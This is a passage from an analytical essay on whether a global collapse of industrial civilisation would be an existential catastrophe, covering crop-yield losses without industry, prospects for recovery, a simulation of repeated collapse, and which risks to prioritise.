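Recovery times are another test. Lawrence and colleagues treat longer, more expensive recoveries as a sign that a system is losing resilience. Researchers would need to track recovery times over decades for shocks of similar size, such as blackouts that cut off the same share of customers. Steadily faster recoveries would favour the view that connection helps societies absorb shocks, at least up to the sizes in the record. Slower recoveries would suggest that reserves are shrinking or that repairs increasingly depend on other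 systems that have failed too.

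## Would a global collapse be an existential catastrophe?

If a shock were too large for the world's networks to absorb, industrial societies might collapse everywhere at once. Such a collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the damage were permanent. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives a permanent global collapse as an example of a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

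### From collapse to permanent loss

The size of the risk depends on four probabilities:

- C, the chance of a global collapse this century
- D, the chance that such a collapse kills at least 10% of humanity
- F, the chance that the survivors then die out or never rebuild
- W, the chance that they rebuild but permanently lose most of humanity's potential anyway, for instance under a tyranny nobody can overthrow

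The existential risk is then C × D × [F + (1 − F) × W]. The figures below are invented.

| | Confident in recovery | In between | Doubtful about recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global collapse (C) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Mass death, if there is a collapse (D) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| No recovery, if there is mass death (F) | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Permanent loss despite recovery (W) | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Existential risk | 0.08% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

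All three columns have the same 8% chance of mass death, but the existential risk in the last column is 40 times that in the first. The formula leaves out both collapses that kill fewer people but still do permanent damage and other hazards that might strike a weakened society.

F is the chance that people never rebuild, and it must be smaller than the chance that they rebuild slowly. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If rebuilding took 2,000 years, the survivors would suffer terribly, but their descendants would still have nearly all of humanity's future ahead of them.

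The right value of F also depends on the cause of the collapse. If falling returns weakened governments over several decades, most farms, mines and libraries would survive. A nuclear war could destroy many of them and also darken the sky.

### Harvests without industry

Most people in ancient societies were farmers, but farming now employs only about a quarter of the world's workers, and 1% or 2% in some rich countries. Roughly half of humanity also depends on food grown with factory-made nitrogen fertiliser. A modern population could therefore fall much further than Rome's before simpler farming could support it.

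*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far harvests would fall if the whole world lost electricity and industry. Such a loss might follow nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, an extreme solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, or a pandemic so deadly that power workers stayed at home. The researchers first measured how crop yields on today's farmland vary with machinery, nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, climate and soil. They then used those relationships to predict yields without the industrial inputs.

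In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their machines, but only about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticide, and no powered irrigation. From the second year, they have no fuel or factory-made chemicals, and they use cattle to pull ploughs and supply manure.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
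| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

These losses are far beyond recent experience. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) found that the worldwide harvest rarely fell by more than 5% between 1961 and 2023.

Yields would fall most where farming is most industrialized. In North America and Oceania, they would fall by about 30% in the first year and almost 48% afterwards. In Europe and South America, they would fall by about 25% and then 44%, and some parts of Central Europe could lose up to 75%. Averaged over both periods, yields would fall by 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa.

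The African figure may be too optimistic, because the model overestimates yields where they are already very low. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues estimate that most countries would also lose a quarter to a half of their food imports. A lack of fuel for ships would make these losses worse.

Moersdorf and colleagues think their estimates of the fall in crop yields are probably too low, since they had no worldwide data on seeds or farmers' skills. This gap is serious because a farm that works without tractors today has trained animals and people who know how to use them, while a farm in Iowa that lost its tractors would have neither. Most corn also grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. An earlier study, which assumed that yields would return to their pre-industrial level, estimated a 60% fall.

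A 45% fall in crop production would not necessarily starve 45% of humanity. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people directly eat only about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, while most of the rest goes to animals. If people ate the animals' share, the remaining crops could provide about as many calories as people eat directly now. Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues conclude in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016) that non-industrial methods could feed everyone several times over.

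The difficulty is getting food to people in time. The world's food reserves normally last only four to seven months, and a country without fuel or telephones would struggle to share them. In *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025) consider an extreme case in which smoke also blocks the sun. They find that draught animals could help farmers feed more than half of the world's population by the fourth year, but billions of people might die before then.

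The length of the power cut therefore matters a lot. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how American food supplies depend on electricity, fuel, the internet, transport and workers, and checks the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack cut power for weeks or months, Americans would eat much less, but there would probably be enough food for everyone if they shared it fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion cut power to most of the country and repairs took a year, there could be famine.

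Florian Jehn, one of Moersdorf's co-authors, likewise says in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* that restoring power within a few months would prevent many of the worst outcomes. However, large transformers are often custom-made and take 12 to 24 months to build even in normal times. Falling returns could lengthen the delay if a country had already used up its spare equipment and had too few engineers.

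Much of this research comes from people connected with ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which campaigns for preparation against such events. ALLFED has published hopeful results as well as alarming ones, which makes simple bias less likely, but independent estimates are scarce. A worldwide loss of power lasting more than a year would probably kill over 10% of humanity, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the toll would be 20% or 80%.

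### Reasons to expect recovery

If 90% of humanity died, about 800 million people would remain. That was roughly the world's population in 1750, shortly before the Industrial Revolution.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that survivors would probably rebuild even after a worldwide collapse. Isolated peoples created civilisations at least seven times without any example to follow. Survivors of a collapse would have domesticated crops and animals, books, and ruined cities full of metal, and it is much easier to reshape an old railing than to smelt iron from ore.

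The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He points out that the survivors would include people with almost every useful skill, and that societies have recovered from severe losses before. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population in about a decade, and Europe rebuilt after the Black Death.

MacAskill draws on work by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who asked in 2020 whether a collapse could lead directly to extinction. Even if 99.99% of people died, about 800,000 would be left, far more than most estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself. Rodriguez thought these survivors would probably avoid extinction, partly because they would live in many separate groups.

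Having many groups greatly reduces the risk of extinction if their fates are independent. Suppose there are 800 groups of 1,000 people and each group has only a 1% chance of surviving. The chance that all the groups die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 0.03%. But if there is a 5% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a very long nuclear winter, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are.

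Food reserves might also last longer if few people survived. Food that would last everyone four to seven months would last a tenth of the population 40 to 70 months. This would help after a pandemic that killed quickly and left the reserves intact, but after a famine, people would already have eaten most of the food.

Past recoveries are weaker evidence that humanity would recover from a global collapse. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and medieval Europe's surviving farmers could go on farming as before. The repeated rise of civilisations also shows only that people can reach an agricultural state with cities, since the Industrial Revolution happened just once. This single occurrence is not strong evidence that industry is hard to invent, because other countries copied Britain before they had a chance to industrialise independently.

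Extinction soon after a collapse looks unlikely unless the original disaster keeps most of the planet uninhabitable. Whether the survivors could rebuild an industrial society is much less certain.

### Reasons to doubt recovery

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Seth Baum and colleagues treat the recovery of farming and the recovery of industry as separate steps. Industry may be harder to rebuild than it was to build the first time, because people have already extracted much of the coal and oil that lay close to the surface. MacAskill thinks enough accessible coal remains for now, but one of his reasons for leaving it in the ground is that a civilization recovering from collapse might need it.

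Survivors could replace some fossil fuels with rivers, which can drive machinery and generate electricity, and with charcoal, which some Brazilian ironworks still use. These sources would support a smaller industry at first, so scarce fossil fuels seem more likely to slow a recovery than to prevent it. However, each failed recovery would leave less fossil fuel for the next attempt.

Lost skills and equipment could also slow recovery. Manheim notes that companies scrap the production lines that made older machines, and that old software often runs only on new machines that imitate the old ones. A community that lost modern computers could not simply go back to those of 1985, because nobody makes them any more. It would have to go back much further, to tools that a local workshop could produce.

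The loss of skills would be uneven. Moersdorf and colleagues expect that farmers on small farms that still use traditional methods could teach others, and many of these farms are in poorer countries. The places that industrialised first might therefore be among the last to recover. But people can rediscover skills, especially if they know it can be done. The loss would be permanent only if every later generation failed to do so.

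Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk, raises a different worry in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023). Survivors of a collapse would inherit weapons of mass destruction, and the most warlike and authoritarian groups might prevail.

Existing nuclear weapons would become less dangerous over time. Most modern warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years, and many would stop working as designed if it weren't replaced. But the plutonium would last for tens of thousands of years, so a later state could build bombs without repeating the hardest part of the work. A rapid recovery might be more dangerous in this respect than a slow one.

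The worry about values has some historical support. MacAskill argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If he is right, a rebuilt civilisation might keep slaves. It might also be fairer than ours, and Kemp thinks past collapses freed many people from oppressive rulers. Bad values would cause an existential catastrophe only if they were permanent. No state has kept the same values forever, but a rebuilt industrial state might have surveillance technology that earlier states lacked.

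These doubts make it unreasonable to treat F and W as zero, but they don't show that either is large. Most of the obstacles would only delay recovery, and survivors would have a very long time to overcome them.

### A thousand years of collapse and recovery

Repeated collapse might be a greater obstacle than a single one. In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) simulated repeated collapse over 1,000 years to find out how much of the time a civilisation would be active and therefore visible from other stars. Vartan (2026) reported the work for ScienceAlert in *A 1,000-Year Simulation Reveals What Could Save Civilization From Collapse*.

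The model works as follows:

1. Each year, an active society uses up a fixed amount of resources and its technology improves by a fixed amount.
2. It collapses if its resources run out or if a random hazard strikes.
3. It stays inactive for a set number of years, then restarts with a set fraction of its original resources.

Blanco and colleagues ran the model 200 times for each of ten imagined futures. Five of them are shown here.

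| Future | Resources used per year | Yearly chance of a hazard | Share of time active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Transhumanism | 0.1 | 0.05% | 99% |
| Deus Ex Machina | 1.3 | 0 | 91% |
| Restoration | 1.5 | 0.1% | 57% |
| Living with the Land | 2.5 | 0 | 38% |

In Living with the Land, society starts with 600 units of resources and exhausts them after 240 years. It then spends 100 years rebuilding and restarts with 60 units, which last only 24 years before it collapses again. Under the same equations, if it restarted with 80% of its original resources instead of 10%, it would be active for about 70% of the time. Halving the rebuilding time would raise the share only to 48%.

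Most of the results follow this pattern. In the seven futures that always collapse, the rate at which society uses resources and the fraction of them it has after a collapse usually matter most, except in the future with a high rate of random hazards. Blanco and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer resources and preserving seeds and practical knowledge. They warn that later people may not understand what earlier people stored for them, since reading how to do something is different from being able to do it.

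But the model cannot show whether real survivors would recover, because its societies always restart after the set delay. It also cannot show whether lost skills would prevent recovery. The share of technology that survives a collapse has almost no effect on the results, because better technology does not help the model's societies find or save resources.

Blanco and colleagues say they chose the model's values to fit each story rather than deriving them from observations. Golden Age never collapses because they gave it no depletion and no hazards, while Living with the Land has the fastest depletion of all even though they describe it as "low-impact". They cite Tainter to support their assumption that centralised societies are fragile, but the model doesn't include a cost of complexity. Its most useful lesson is that a recovery may be short if survivors inherit few resources and use them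 as quickly as before.

### Collapse and other hazards

Diminishing returns on complexity could increase existential risk without causing a complete collapse. If falling returns left governments with few spare resources, they might cut disease laboratories, neglect the safety of nuclear weapons or fail to agree on rules for dangerous technology. Suppose hazards other than collapse have a 0.05% yearly chance of causing an existential catastrophe while institutions work well, and 0.2% while they work badly. Over 50 years, the total risk from these hazards would be about 2.5% if institutions worked well and 9.5% if they worked badly.

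One disaster can also damage the means of dealing with the next. ALLFED summarises a study in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia destroys 3% of the world's industry, but broken supply chains cut industrial output by up to 25%. In another ALLFED study, the cold after a severe nuclear war could freeze water pipes serving more than two billion people. Factories would have to produce replacement pipes and heating cables when they were least able to.

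Estimating each hazard separately and adding up the results is therefore risky. Ord's book is the best-known example of that approach, and Jehn, Engler and colleagues report that other researchers find it too simple.

However, a complete collapse could reduce some dangers. In 2020, Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and a one in thirty chance that engineered pandemics would. His estimate for all natural hazards combined was one in 10,000. Survivors without power stations could hardly build advanced AI or design a virus. They would be less prepared for an asteroid or a volcanic eruption, but those risks are much smaller by Ord's estimates.

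The danger may therefore be greatest before a collapse, when the laboratories and weapons still work but the institutions that control them are failing. The danger could return if the survivors rebuilt industry, because they would face the same technologies again. So slow decline deserves attention even from someone confident that humanity would recover from a collapse.

### Whether prevention costs too much complexity

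Preventing catastrophes requires institutions that watch for solar storms, inspect laboratories and manage grain reserves. By Tainter's reasoning, each new agency adds complexity, so creating these agencies might move a society closer to collapse if its returns on complexity are already too low.

This would defeat the case for prevention only if the new agencies also cost more than they achieved. Low returns on a society's overall spending do not show that. A country may waste money on extra layers of management and still have no spare transformers, and the first few transformers would be well worth buying.

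Suppose a programme costs $10 billion a year and reduces the yearly chance of global collapse by 0.01 percentage points. If a collapse destroyed just one year of world output, or about $110 trillion, the programme would save an average of $11 billion a year. That is more than it costs, even without counting the deaths or the later years of lost output.

Tainter's reasoning still poses a problem. The programme costs money every year, while its benefit may come once in a century or never. A government with almost no surplus might not be able to afford even a very good investment without closing something else.

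The answer is to choose measures that need little continuing organisation. Moersdorf and colleagues and Blanco and colleagues discuss most of these:

| Measure | Organisation it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger grain reserves | Buyers, warehouses and inspectors | Expensive, and could raise food prices |
| A stronger electricity grid | Some testing and maintenance | Less help against cyberattacks or a lack of workers |
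| Farming with fewer purchased inputs | Little | Often needs more land or labour |
| Local seeds, hand tools and printed manuals | Little | Of limited use without practice |
| Fewer nuclear weapons | Inspectors, but fewer forces to run | Rivals have to agree |

The choice makes a large difference to cost. Feeding one person for a year takes about 220 kilograms of grain, so a year's supply for everyone would be 1.8 billion tonnes, about three-fifths of an annual world harvest. At $250 a tonne, the grain would cost roughly $450 billion, not including storage. Printed farming manuals for every village would cost a tiny fraction of that, but they would not feed anyone during the first winter.

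Manheim also recommends looking for cheap ways to reduce fragility. Some of these save money even in ordinary years. A farmer who needs less fertiliser, for example, has lower bills and some protection if the factories stop producing it. Such measures can increase a society's surplus, and when they do, Tainter's objection does not apply.

Other dangers may have no cheap solution. Checking that nobody is making a dangerous virus, for example, may always take skilled inspectors in many countries. Tainter's theory gives a reason to fund these inspectors by cutting less useful work, but not a reason to do without them.

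### Which risks to tackle first

The best priority depends partly on whose interests count. With the invented figures from the start, there is an 8% chance that at least 800 million people die, or at least 64 million deaths on average. Halving the chance of collapse would therefore save at least 32 million people on average. This gives anyone who cares mainly about people alive now a strong reason to prevent collapse, and whether the survivors would recover hardly affects that reason.

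The debate matters much more to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future. On Ord's estimate, cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would reduce existential risk by about 0.33 percentage points. Halving the chance of collapse would reduce it by 0.04 points for someone confident in recovery, about 0.4 on the middle figures and about 1.6 for someone doubtful. Someone confident in recovery therefore has more reason to work on single hazards that could kill everyone or cause some other permanent loss, but for someone who doubts it, preventing collapse is at least as important.

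Preparing for recovery is most valuable if the doubtful are right. Halving both F and W in their column would reduce existential risk by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as halving the chance of collapse. Preparation might also be far cheaper than preventing collapse, since it could consist largely of seeds, tools and teaching. But it would save few of the people who would otherwise die in the collapse itself, unless the same supplies also helped them grow food in the first year.

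If collapse is dangerous mainly because a weakened society would handle other hazards badly, then preventing collapse and tackling single hazards overlap more. A government would then do best to protect the institutions that manage the worst hazards, such as those that guard nuclear weapons and detect new diseases, and to look for savings elsewhere first.
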